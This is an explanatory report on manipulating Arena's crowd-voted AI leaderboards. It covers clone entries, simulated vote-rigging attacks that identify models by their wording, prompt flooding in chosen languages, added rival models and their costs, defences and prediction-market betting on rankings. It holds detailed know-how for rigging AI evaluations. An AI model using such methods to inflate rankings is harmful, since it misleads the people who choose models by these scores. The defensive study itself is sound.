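| A2, B, A1 | A | B |
| B, A1, A2 | B | B |
| B, A2, A1 | B | B |

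A's chance of leading drops from four in six to three in six, which is what it had without the clone. The difference comes from the fourth row, where A2 got lucky but A had chosen A1. To benefit from a lucky copy, A would have to know in advance which copy would be lucky.

ICML, a machine-learning conference, has tried a related scheme that asks authors to rank their own papers and averages the scores that contradict their order. Averaging would not remove the advantage of cloning, because in the fourth row the average of A1 and A2 would still beat B half the time, and A would lead 58% of the time overall.

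### How much gain remains

The new-competitor effect survives the correction, so clones can still help slightly. Hays and colleagues describe the remaining gain as at most of order 1/√s, which means that four times as many votes per pair would halve the limit. With m models, their full bound on the new-competitor effect is

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

More votes don't shrink the first term, and the proof allows C_m to grow roughly as m to the power ¾. If the unknown constant in C_m is about 1, a ranking of 427 models would need about 8,800 votes per pair to bring the second term below 1, while pairs on Arena get tens to hundreds. A probability can't change by more than 1, so with that constant the bound guarantees nothing for a ranking of Arena's size.

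The simulations are better evidence that the method works. When developers ranked their own models correctly, clones produced essentially no gain on average in any of the six rankings, though a few models near the middle still rose by up to about two places.

### Developers who misjudge their models

A correct self-ranking also makes the scores more accurate. The researchers prove that it can't increase the largest error in any model's score. In the simulations, the corrected ranking had fewer pairs of models in the wrong order, often dozens fewer. This is a modest improvement, since a ranking of 300 models contains about 45,000 pairs.

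They then simulated developers misjudging their models by adding random errors to the true strengths before deriving each developer's order. You-Rank-We-Rank remained more accurate than the current method at most error levels, but became less accurate once the errors reversed about as many pairs as there were models, or roughly 300 pairs in a ranking of 300.

To meet this requirement, a developer would need to know its models' scores about as precisely as Arena does. If neighbouring models are 3 points apart, as they were near the top in March 2026, errors of about 5 points in the developer's estimates would reverse that many pairs. Estimating scores that precisely through private testing would take around 4,200 votes per model.

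A developer that knows less could lower a good model's score by mistake, and under the basic method no number of votes would correct this. The researchers therefore offer a variant that applies the developer's order only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so the site ignores that order once the votes clearly separate two models. The guarantee against clones holds only if the intervals are wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true scores at once.

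### Reasons to misreport

Even a well-informed developer may not want to report the true order of its models. Suppose it has a strong closed model that can't win the overall ranking and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead its class. The developer does better to put the open model first, because if it truthfully puts the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will drag down the open one.

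Applying the correction separately within each ranking solves this problem, because the closed model isn't in the open-weight ranking. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer then does best by being honest, whatever the number of votes, provided that it enters one copy of each model. However, two models could appear in opposite orders on different rankings, which would confuse readers.

Their proof does not account for marketing. Anthropic held fifth to tenth place on Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 fifth at 1,507 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 eighth at 1,502. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, Anthropic could rank Fable 5.2 first among its own models. None of its other models would then score above 1,502, so Fable 5.2 would take fifth place and Anthropic would lose no places. Since the gap is small, this might correct a chance error in the votes, or it might just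 promote the newest product.

Timing is a more serious weakness, because developers enter models one after another. A could enter A1, wait for its score, and add A2 only if A1 fell behind B. If A then ranked A2 above A1, A1's poor score would not hold A2 down, and A's chance of leading would return to about two-thirds. The researchers acknowledge that sequential clones could defeat a simple version of their method.

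The site can't simply bar a developer's new entries from ranking above its old ones, because new models usually are better. Arena's changelog lists five dated versions of an experimental Amazon chat model added to the text ranking between October 2025 and March 2026. Nothing suggests these were clones, but a series of clones would look the same in the changelog.

### What counts as a copy

The theory assumes that each developer has a definite list of distinct models, but on Arena it is often unclear what counts as a distinct model. According to *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, Claude Opus 4.6 held both first and second place on 8 April 2026, once with extended reasoning and once without. Listing both settings helps buyers, because reasoning takes extra time and tokens, but it also gives Anthropic two chances at first place. In September 2025,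 LMArena listed ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 under several names, partly because another company, fal.ai, hosted some of the versions.

You-Rank-We-Rank has an advantage over a rule against clones because nobody has to decide which entries are copies. Anthropic would only have to choose which setting to put first. To enforce a rule against clones, Arena would have to define them and then inspect models whose weights the developers keep secret. A developer could also evade the rule by changing a copy slightly.

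### Whether Arena would adopt it

Arena's policy in October 2026 did not ask developers to rank their own models. To adopt the method, Arena would have to publish scores lower than those calculated from the votes alone and explain to paying customers why their models had dropped. Arena itself also adds public models to the site, so it would need a default order for developers that declined to provide one, because they might otherwise avoid the correction.

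Existing rules discourage public clones a little. Developers must keep a newly launched model available for at least 30 days or it loses its place in the ranking, and they can't stop the test of a public model that is doing badly. Arena may also retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, but it decides case by case.

### Caps, ties and other formulas

A cap on entries, like the one Singh and colleagues wanted for private tests, would be easier to explain. It would stop a developer from flooding the ranking, but with three entries, A could still raise its chance against B from one half to three-quarters. It would also penalise developers with many different products. A cap of three on the November text ranking would have forced Anthropic to remove at least three of its six models in the top ten, including older ones that readers might want to compare with their replacements.

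Arena could get much of the benefit of You-Rank-We-Rank by asking each developer to name one entry per ranking before voting starts. The developer's other entries would appear with a score but no rank. A would be back at one half, and no score would need correcting. Developers could still replace the named entry later, so this rule would have the same weakness over time.

Another possibility is to change the rating formula. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method from Google DeepMind that leaves all ratings unchanged when someone adds an exact copy of a model. It addresses a different distortion, the effect of a copy on other models' ratings. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of battles, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%, so each averages 50%. Adding a copy of C raises B's average to 53% and lowers A's to 47%, although neither model has changed. The method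 prevents this by treating the comparison as a strategic game, in which a second copy of C adds no new option. But it takes the measured win rates as given. On Arena, two copies would have different win rates by chance, and the luckier one could still get the higher rating.

Reporting ties would help more. Hays and colleagues studied rankings without ties because Arena no longer allows ties. Under Arena's old rule, models with overlapping confidence intervals could share a rank, so two equally strong rivals with equally wide intervals would almost always share first place. Each would be first alone about 0.3% of the time, and submitting a clone of one would raise that figure only to about 0.5%.

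Shared ranks would still give some developers a reason to submit clones. If a model is truly 10 points weaker than the leader and each score has a margin of error of 5 points, their intervals would overlap half the time, and the model would then share first place. Adding a clone would raise the chance that at least one copy shares first place to about two-thirds, the same gain that A gets from a clone under the current ranking.

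## Rigged votes, chosen prompts and added rivals

A developer that enters clones benefits from chance even when the votes are honest. Someone acting in bad faith could also cast dishonest votes, ask many questions that suit one model, or enter models only to lower a rival's score. Researchers have simulated all three methods on Arena's past votes and found that they can move models many places in the rankings.

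### Votes for a model the voter has recognised

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that a determined user can vote for a favourite model even when the models' names are hidden. Each model has habits of wording, and software trained on past answers recognised most of the 22 models tested with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers included staff from Google, whose models compete on the site, and Angelopoulos and Chiang from Arena itself.

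They told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and tested it only in simulations, using about 1.7 million past votes. Their simulated attacker sends prompts until the target model appears, then votes for or against it.

| Simulated attack | Dishonest votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
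| Push ChatGPT-4o from 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Raise Llama 13B from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker spends most of the effort waiting for the target model to appear, which happens in about one battle in 65 if all 129 models are equally likely to be drawn. Models with many votes were also harder to move. According to the paper, a shift of one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in its own results a version of GPT-4o with 77,509 votes took 3,125 more to fall from third to fourth.

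The vote counts probably leave out votes the attacker casts by mistake. The simulation assumes that the software wrongly detects the target in 5% of the battles where it is absent. In 1,000 battles, that means about 49 false alarms and 15 correct identifications, so the attacker would cast roughly four times as many votes as the paper reports.

### Votes on every battle

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who identifies both models in every battle and votes whichever way helps the target most. With 20,000 dishonest votes, this attacker raised the target about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. In one demonstration with about 27,000 new votes, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places.

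The method raised the target five or six places even when the target never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. The targets started around 92nd place on average, so these results are weak evidence about the top of the ranking. In a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and software that sometimes misidentified models, the average gain was three to five places.

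Other simulations also found large effects. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a model's rank changed by as many as five places when 10% of the votes were dishonest or careless. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) used 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025. They needed about 3,000 dishonest votes to bring a model from 5th place to first, about 8,000 from 15th, and about 9,000 from 45th. They caution that these figures are not estimates of what an attack on the live site would take.

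### How other models' results lift the target

When every pair of models meets equally often, Arena's method ranks models by total wins, known as the Borda count, so a vote between two other models can help the target.

Suppose A, B and C each play 100 battles against each of the others. B beats A 56 times, A beats C 70 times, and B beats C 60 times. B leads with 116 wins to A's 114. The table shows three ways for A's supporters to change that.

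| Votes counted | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes on ordinary prompts | 114 | 116 | 70 | B |
| Three users who prefer B's answer to C's vote for C | 114 | 113 | 73 | A |
| Each pair plays 20 more battles in a language that suits A | 142 | 132 | 86 | A |
| Someone enters an exact copy of C | 184 | 176 | 120 | A |

In the second row, A passes B even though nobody casts a dishonest vote on A. B loses three more battles to a weak model, which lowers its score below A's.

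The third row contains only honest votes. A wins 14 of the 20 extra battles against each rival, while B and C split theirs evenly. A's supporters have changed the questions, which changes the average that the ranking measures.

In the last row, A gains because it beats C more often than B does, so the copy of C gives A another 70 wins and B only 60. This differs from entering a clone of one's own model, because A's developer doesn't need the copy itself to rank well.

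Pairs of models on Arena don't meet equally often, so total wins don't give the exact ranking. The same three methods can still work because the ranking calculation combines results from all battles.

### The 2026 tests

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested all three methods on about 100,000 votes that Arena had released, covering 55 models. The researchers work at universities and acknowledge support from public research grants.

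| Method | What the researchers added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Chosen prompts | Up to 10,000 battles in one language | 15 places |
| Added models | Up to ten copies of one model | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts and added models | Both of the above | 45 places |

With strategic voting, 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places and eight moved into the top five. A quicker rule, which requires the attacker to recognise only the target model, brought 15 models into the top five, though none rose more than 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The models that rose most started just below a group of rivals with slightly higher scores.

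These results assume that the attacker always identifies the models correctly. When the researchers tested identification separately, their software was right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for closed ones, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They consider this good enough for the quicker rule. But closed models hold many of the top places, and misidentifying them often would make the attack less effective. Huang and colleagues identified closed models more accurately, using prompts for which they had already trained their software.

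An attacker who chooses the prompts doesn't need to recognise any model. In the simulation, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. Some models changed rank after only 500 added battles.

Luck probably exaggerates these gains. For each model, the researchers picked the language in which it ranked highest, even if that language had as few as 20 battles, and added copies of battles that users had already judged. A model that won a few Hungarian battles by chance would win the copies too. A real attacker would have to ask new questions, and the model might not win those. The gains tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer battles, which is consistent with luck playing a part.

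But the method probably doesn't depend entirely on luck. When the researchers grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, they still found gains of up to 14 places.

Adding models usually raised the target by one to seven places, though one model jumped from 19th to fourth. Ten copies is a large addition to a dataset of this size, since the average model took part in about 3,600 battles and ten copies with the same record would add about 36,000. The copies also repeat any luck in the original results.

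Ordinary entries can also change other models' ranks. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without each family of models and found that including a family could move an unrelated model up or down by as many as four places. Some of these shifts were no larger than those from removing the same number of battles at random, but others were larger. A developer's rank can therefore change because a competitor released a model, even if no one acted in bad faith.

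The 45-place gain is an extreme case. It moved one model in a table of 55 from 46th or lower into the top ten. Only nine models gained more than ten places from the combined method.

### From 100,000 votes to nine million

Arena's main text ranking uses many more votes than this dataset, which covers models from 2024 and earlier. Fleisig and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Changing the same percentage of votes produced about the same gain, so the number of dishonest votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the total.

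The largest gains from strategic voting required up to 10% of the votes. That would be up to 920,000 in the text ranking of November 2026, which had 9.2 million. At one vote a minute, casting 920,000 votes would take about 15,000 hours. A rise of two or three places might take up to 180,000 votes. A large company could pay for that much work but would have trouble hiding it.

This estimate is too reassuring for new models, which have far fewer votes than established ones. Suppose a model has n honest votes, has won half its battles against equally strong opponents, and receives k dishonest votes in its favour. To gain 10 Arena points, it needs a win rate of 51.4%:

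$$\frac{n/2+k}{n+k}=0.514 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k\approx 0.03\,n$$

The leader of the text ranking in November 2026 had 4,273 votes. A new model with that many votes would need only about 130 dishonest ones to gain 10 points, enough to move up about three places near the top of the March 2026 ranking. If all 427 models were equally likely to appear, an attacker would need about 28,000 prompts to encounter the model 130 times. The real number would be lower because Arena has retired many of the 427.

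A 10-point gain is about the size of the model's margin of error, so its published rank spread might barely change even as its raw rank rose.

Rankings with fewer votes are easier to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply to Arena's code and search rankings, which have about as many votes as their dataset. By the same formula, 18 dishonest votes would be enough for a gain of 10 points on the narrow ranking whose leader had 605 votes. An attacker could also target Arena's many other rankings, including those for documents, images, video and several kinds of coding.

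Image rankings have the same weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that software could identify an image's source among 22 models about 85% of the time, for roughly $5.40 per image.

### Making attacks expensive

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's staff on defences and judged them by how much they added to an attacker's costs. If the attacker needs N prompts or votes and each account allows m of them, the total is

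$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{software}} + \lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}}$$

where the three c terms are the costs of training the identification software, getting one account, and sending one prompt or vote. On a site with no defences, the first term is almost the whole cost, and the researchers put it at $440. Arena already had bot protection, so its real cost was higher.

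One proposal was to reject or discount repeated prompts. The researchers estimated that an attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 on new training for each prompt, or about $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place. But Min and colleagues found that their software worked on new prompts without further training, so the extra cost would be much smaller for an attacker with similar software.

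Bot detection and voting limits make large attacks harder. In May 2025, LMArena said it ran automated checks on every chat and vote, limited daily votes from each internet address, and delayed publishing results so that staff could fix problems. Earlier that year, Cohere's researchers had run a script on the site despite its bot protection, although LMArena's filters discarded the script's votes.

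It is unclear which of these measures still apply. Arena's current FAQ tells users to submit "as many prompts and votes as you'd like", and the Arena policy in force in October 2026 doesn't list any security measures. Arena has a good reason not to describe its defences in detail, but users then have to take them on trust.

Verified accounts would make it more expensive to vote under many identities. They could also change who takes part, since some people use the site for its anonymity. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence can completely stop a rich attacker who hires many real people.

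### Spotting dishonest voters

Arena can also look for suspicious votes. Huang and colleagues tested a method that compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users and flags a pattern that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. When the target was absent from a battle, the method caught attackers who voted at random but missed those who followed the public ranking.

The researchers then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone copying it would stand out. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but put more models in the wrong order, which would undermine a site whose main product is an accurate ranking.

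Min and colleagues reached a similar result. Their attacker could cut the detection rate to 20% by also casting some ordinary votes, while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding votes for any model whose chance of winning, based on existing scores, was below 30%, but the more efficient attackers still gained six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes when a weaker model gave the better answer, which would make the gaps between models look larger than they are.

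In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically unusual. It said these votes were arbitrary and not based on quality. The filter should catch careless users and crude attacks. Arena hasn't published the filter's error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many dishonest votes it misses or how many honest ones it removes.

### Balancing the prompts

None of these checks works well against chosen prompts, because the votes can be honest. A campaign to ask questions in Hungarian may look the same in the data as a rise in the site's popularity in Hungary. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that many questions in one language can't dominate.

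Giving every language exactly equal weight could make the problem worse. With 40 languages, each would count for 2.5% of the score. If one of them had only 20 of 100,000 votes, each of its votes would count 125 times as much as an average vote does now, so an attacker would need very few. Arena could instead cap each language at its usual share of the total. That would limit the effect of a sudden surge of votes in one language without giving extra weight to languages with few votes, though the ranking would be slow to reflect real changes in who uses the site.

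Fleisig and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, a formula in which similar prompts and answers add less and less to a model's score.

### Harmonic weighting

Under its current policy, Arena lists only models entered by the companies that made them, which makes it difficult to add copies of another company's model. A developer could still release weak models of its own that happen to hurt a rival, so Fleisig and colleagues looked for a formula that would reduce the effect.

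The idea comes from elections. Kiribati has used the Borda count, and researchers have documented strategic voting and nomination there. Nauru uses a harmonic version, in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point and the third gets a third of a point. Extra candidates near the bottom of a ballot therefore matter little, and the same tactics seem to work far less well.

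Arena's users never rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues had to adapt the method. They first order the models by their head-to-head results, then give the wins of the model in place r the weight

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

The number β sets the strength of the adjustment, and a value of zero leaves the current method unchanged. The table shows the gains from adding models at each strength. The last column, calculated from the paper's measure of agreement between rankings, gives the number of pairs that change order when nobody is cheating.

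| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs reordered, out of 1,485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 110 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raises the average gain. A setting of 0.5 looks like a better compromise, because it lowers both gains and changes the honest ranking less.

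The weights may also favour models that are already ahead. With β at 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts in full, while a win by the second-placed model counts as 62.5% of a win. If the two split 100 battles evenly, the leader would be credited with 50 wins and its rival with about 31. Before using such a formula, Arena would need to check that it doesn't turn tiny differences into large gaps.

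### No known case

No developer has been publicly shown to have rigged Arena's votes, flooded it with chosen prompts or added models to hurt a rival. Arena's team said in the 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Min and colleagues collected some answers from the site to test their identification software, but neither they nor the other researchers tried to change the live ranking.

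This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The simulated attackers who escaped detection did so by voting much like ordinary users, and Arena has released too few votes for outsiders to look for real attackers. Arena also has a commercial reason not to publicise an attack that succeeded.

Developers would be the best placed to rig votes, because they can check an anonymous answer against their own model's records. But they would also have the most to lose if an employee or a hired voter talked, and they can use private testing to raise a score within Arena's rules. People with no model to improve, such as those who bet on which company will lead, may be more tempted to rig votes.

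## Prizes and bets tied to the ranking

A high rank earns developers money indirectly, through publicity and sales. Other people can profit directly from Arena's votes, by winning prizes the site's operators have offered for predicting them or by betting on which model or company will lead.

### A prize for predicting votes

LMSYS (2024) announced a contest that May with Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Entrants received more than 55,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with the users' votes. They had until 5 August to build software that predicted which of two answers a user would prefer, and the organisers tested it on 25,000 hidden examples. The first prize was $25,000, the next three were $20,000 each, and the fifth was $15,000, for a total of $100,000.

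Golubev, an engineer who finished 33rd, describes the winner's method in a short review, *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*. The winner first trained large open-weight models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B on five different splits of the data, then trained five copies of a much smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, to reproduce their predictions. The copies differed only in a small set of added weights, so the winner could average those weights to produce a single model.

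A developer training a chatbot to win votes can use an accurate predictor as the reward model. With 9 billion parameters, the predictor is small enough to run on a very large number of answers. LMSYS itself promoted this use, saying the contest was potentially "one of the best testbeds for reward modeling".

The prizes went to people who predicted votes. No preference arena or sponsor appears to pay developers a cash prize for rank itself.

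### How a bet on the ranking settles

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) explains how contracts work on Kalshi, which has offered bets on AI models since 2023. A contract costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, so someone who buys at 40 cents gains 60 cents if they are right and loses 40 if they are wrong. They can also sell early if the price rises.

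Both exchanges run a monthly market on the best AI model and settle it on Arena's text ranking with style control removed. The table shows the rules for 31 December 2026, from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). DeFi Rate covers prediction markets and advertises sign-up offers for both exchanges.

| Rule | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | One model | One company |
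| Time of the check (US Eastern) | 10 a.m. | Noon |
| Column that decides | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| First tie-break | Higher Arena score | Higher Arena score, unrounded if necessary |
| Later tie-breaks | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of companies |

Rank (UB) is the best place that the confidence intervals allow, so several models can share first place. Breaking ties by score removes the protection this would otherwise give against reading too much into a small lead. The highest-scoring model is always first or tied for first, because no other model's whole interval can lie above its own, and it wins any tie on score. A 1-point lead therefore pays as much as a 100-point lead, even if the votes aren't enough to tell which model is better.

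Bets on the two exchanges can also have different outcomes. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three models listed on Kalshi lost because the top-ranked model wasn't among them. On 24 November, three Google models led Arena's text ranking with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. If the first two swapped places, a bet on Google would be unaffected, but someone betting on a single model could lose their whole stake.

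Another type of Kalshi contract pays if a company has the top-ranked model on any day before a deadline, even if it leads for only one day.

### How much people bet

DeFi Rate put trading in the November 2026 markets at about $1.95 million across both exchanges by 24 November. That is small compared with earlier volumes, as these selected months show.

| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
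|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | $0.29 million |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | $0.47 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | $3.23 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | $0.06 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $0.10 million |

From August 2025 to October 2026, the monthly markets had a total volume of about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. These totals exclude longer-running markets, such as Kalshi's on the best AI at the end of 2025, where traders had exchanged $8.1 million by late August of that year, according to PYMNTS.

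Trading volume is a poor measure of how much anyone could win. Kalshi's figure values every contract at $1, even if the buyer paid 5 cents, and a contract that changes hands three times is counted three times. Buying a large position would also push up the price.

Traders can make money without cheating. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, describes a day trader who noticed that other bettors were misreading a ranking site as favouring OpenAI's new GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini and made $10,000 within hours as others came to agree with him. He had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since the start of that year and made $170,000, or about 5 cents per dollar traded.

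### What a trader could gain by moving a rank

Suppose model B is 3 points behind model A shortly before a market settles, and a contract on B costs 30 cents. A trader buys 25,000 contracts for $7,500. If B leads when the market settles, the contracts pay $25,000, a profit of $17,500.

If 30% is B's true chance of leading, the trader expects to break even. But dishonest votes could raise that chance. With N contracts bought at price p, a chance q of winning after the interference, and a cost C for the votes, the expected profit is

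$$E[\text{profit}] = N\,(q-p) - C$$

The number of votes depends on how many B already has. Extending the earlier calculation for a 10-point gain, a model with n honest votes needs k dishonest ones to gain g points:

$$k = \frac{n}{2}\left(10^{g/400}-1\right)$$

| A's lead over B | If B has 4,273 votes | If B has 40,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 37 votes | 350 votes |
| 10 points | 127 votes | 1,190 votes |
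| 30 points | 403 votes | 3,770 votes |

The first vote count is the leading model's in November 2026. At that count, about 40 dishonest votes would move B past A. If Arena drew all 427 models equally often, B would appear about once in 213 prompts, so the trader would need about 8,500 prompts. At one prompt a minute and $20 an hour, the work would cost about $2,800. If the votes raised B's chance of leading from 30% to 80%, the expected profit would be $12,500 minus $2,800, or $9,700. The trader would break even if the votes raised that chance by 11 percentage points.

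This calculation favours the trader because it leaves out the cost of software to recognise B, votes cast on the wrong model, and the risk that Arena discards the votes or that new honest votes push B back down. If the trader needed a thousand votes, roughly the number in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, finding B that often by hand would cost about $71,000, four times the most this trader could win. But a trader who also voted against A would need only about half as many prompts, and a bot that got past Arena's defences could send them far more cheaply.

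The plan makes sense only in a close race with a new model, and only if enough other people are betting. In late November, Polymarket's price implied a 97% chance for Google. Anthropic contracts cost only about 1.5 cents because Anthropic was unlikely to catch up.

Kalshi's terms for its contract on the top model, *TOPMODEL*, set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model for each member. On US exchanges, traders can normally exceed such a level, but the exchange may then question them about the position and order them to reduce it.

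### A single moment, in either direction

A developer that rigged votes would want its model to rank high for as long as it sold the model. A bettor needs the ranking to match the bet only at the moment the contract specifies in advance. A bettor who sells before then may profit from even a brief change in the ranking, if it moves the contract's price.

Bettors can also profit by buying a "No" contract on the leader, which pays out if any other model overtakes it. This gives them a reason to vote against the leader, whichever model they vote for instead. A developer benefits from a rival's fall only if its own model moves up as a result. A developer caught cheating could also lose customers, a risk that an anonymous trader doesn't face.

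Arena's checks may come too late to affect the bet. Kalshi's terms exclude any revision to the ranking made after the contract expires. The trader would therefore keep the money even if Arena removed the dishonest votes and corrected the ranking a day later.

Something similar may have happened with music. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes a song that briefly topped a US Spotify chart in June 2026. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out bets that it would finish first. Nobody has publicly shown that a bettor arranged the streams.

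Castle suggests that exchanges delay payment while a site checks for fraud, and keep markets small compared with the cost of an attack. An exchange could also settle bets using the average score over the last two weeks of the month. A trader would then have to rig votes earlier and keep the model ahead for longer, which would give Arena more time to notice.

The bets could also make rigging easier to discover. Bettors on the other side lose money if someone moves the ranking, so they have a reason to look for strange changes and complain. But they can't see individual votes, so they would have little evidence to offer.

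### Inside knowledge

Some people don't need to change the ranking because they already know what it will show. A developer's staff may know from private testing roughly how a model will score before the public knows it exists, and they may also know its release date. Arena's own staff can see every developer's results and know about coming updates and changes in method.

Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists four Polymarket contracts on the score at which Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter the ranking. Traders exchanged about $500,000 on thresholds of 1,520, 1,530, 1,540 and 1,550. The model passed 1,530 but not 1,540. Anyone who had seen a precise score from a private test could have bet, with little risk, that the model would pass the first of those two thresholds and that it would miss the second.

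There is no public case of anyone at a developer or at Arena using inside knowledge to bet on the ranking. The known cases of insider trading involve other bets.

OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

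In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to bet on Polymarket. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million over seven weeks in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that he bet on which people Google users had searched for most that year. The bets had nothing to do with Arena. In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the law firm Debevoise called the case the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

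The remaining evidence is circumstantial. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information. Gizmodo reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts that suggested inside knowledge of OpenAI.

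Well-timed bets alone are weak evidence of inside information. Bets on that December release came to nearly $10 million in a week, according to The Information, and with so many people betting, some would have picked the right date by luck. Singling out the winners makes them look better informed than they were. Others may have used public clues, such as an unfamiliar code name on Arena.

Inside knowledge harms other bettors more than it harms people who use the ranking to choose a model, because an employee who bets on a score they have already seen doesn't change it. The ranking is at risk when the same person can also affect the result. A developer's employee might decide a bet by influencing whether a strong model enters the ranking on 30 December or 2 January, and an Arena employee might do so by influencing whether an update appears before or after the exchanges check the ranking. Neither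 would need any dishonest votes.

### Who may bet and who may vote

Kalshi bars three groups from trading a contract: employees of the organisation whose data settles it, people with important non-public information about it, and people who can influence the outcome. The rule clearly covers Arena's staff and developers' staff who know unreleased scores. Read literally, the third category also includes every Arena voter, since each vote slightly affects the scores, but Kalshi could hardly enforce it that way.

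Polymarket updated its rules in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). It now forbids bets based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by people in a position to influence the event. Kalshi was planning to block some people before they could trade, and DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms* names athletes, coaches, sports officials and political candidates. It doesn't mention AI companies' staff, who would be harder to identify because no public list shows who has seen a private score.

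Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids users to manipulate the ranking, cast "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", or pay or accept payment for votes. It also bans automated access and second accounts. A trader who voted for a model because of a bet would break these rules, but the agreement doesn't list betting itself as forbidden, so a trader who bets but votes sincerely seems to comply. Arena has no known public rule on bets by its own staff, though it may have an internal one.

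US law also bars regulated exchanges from listing contracts that are susceptible to manipulation, as Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) explains. Simulated attacks on Arena's past votes give regulators a reason to ask whether a contract on its ranking is susceptible. The exchanges could answer that nobody has shown that a bettor rigged the live ranking, and that Arena filters suspicious votes. That defence would be stronger if they waited for Arena to finish filtering before they paid out.

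## What developers build when they compete on a leaderboard

Bettors and vote-riggers try to change the ranking without changing any model. Developers can also respond to a ranking by building different models, which affects people who have never heard of Arena. Hays and colleagues did not study this response, because their game about copies kept each developer's models fixed. Three other teams studied it in 2026 and reached different conclusions, mainly because they made different assumptions about what a developer's effort produces.

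### A race that doesn't settle

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a benchmark with fixed questions. Developers know each model's underlying quality, but the benchmark's designer doesn't. A developer can put effort into preparing its model for this particular test, for example by training it on questions in the same format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from malpractice such as training on the test questions themselves. Meta denied training Llama 4 on test questions.

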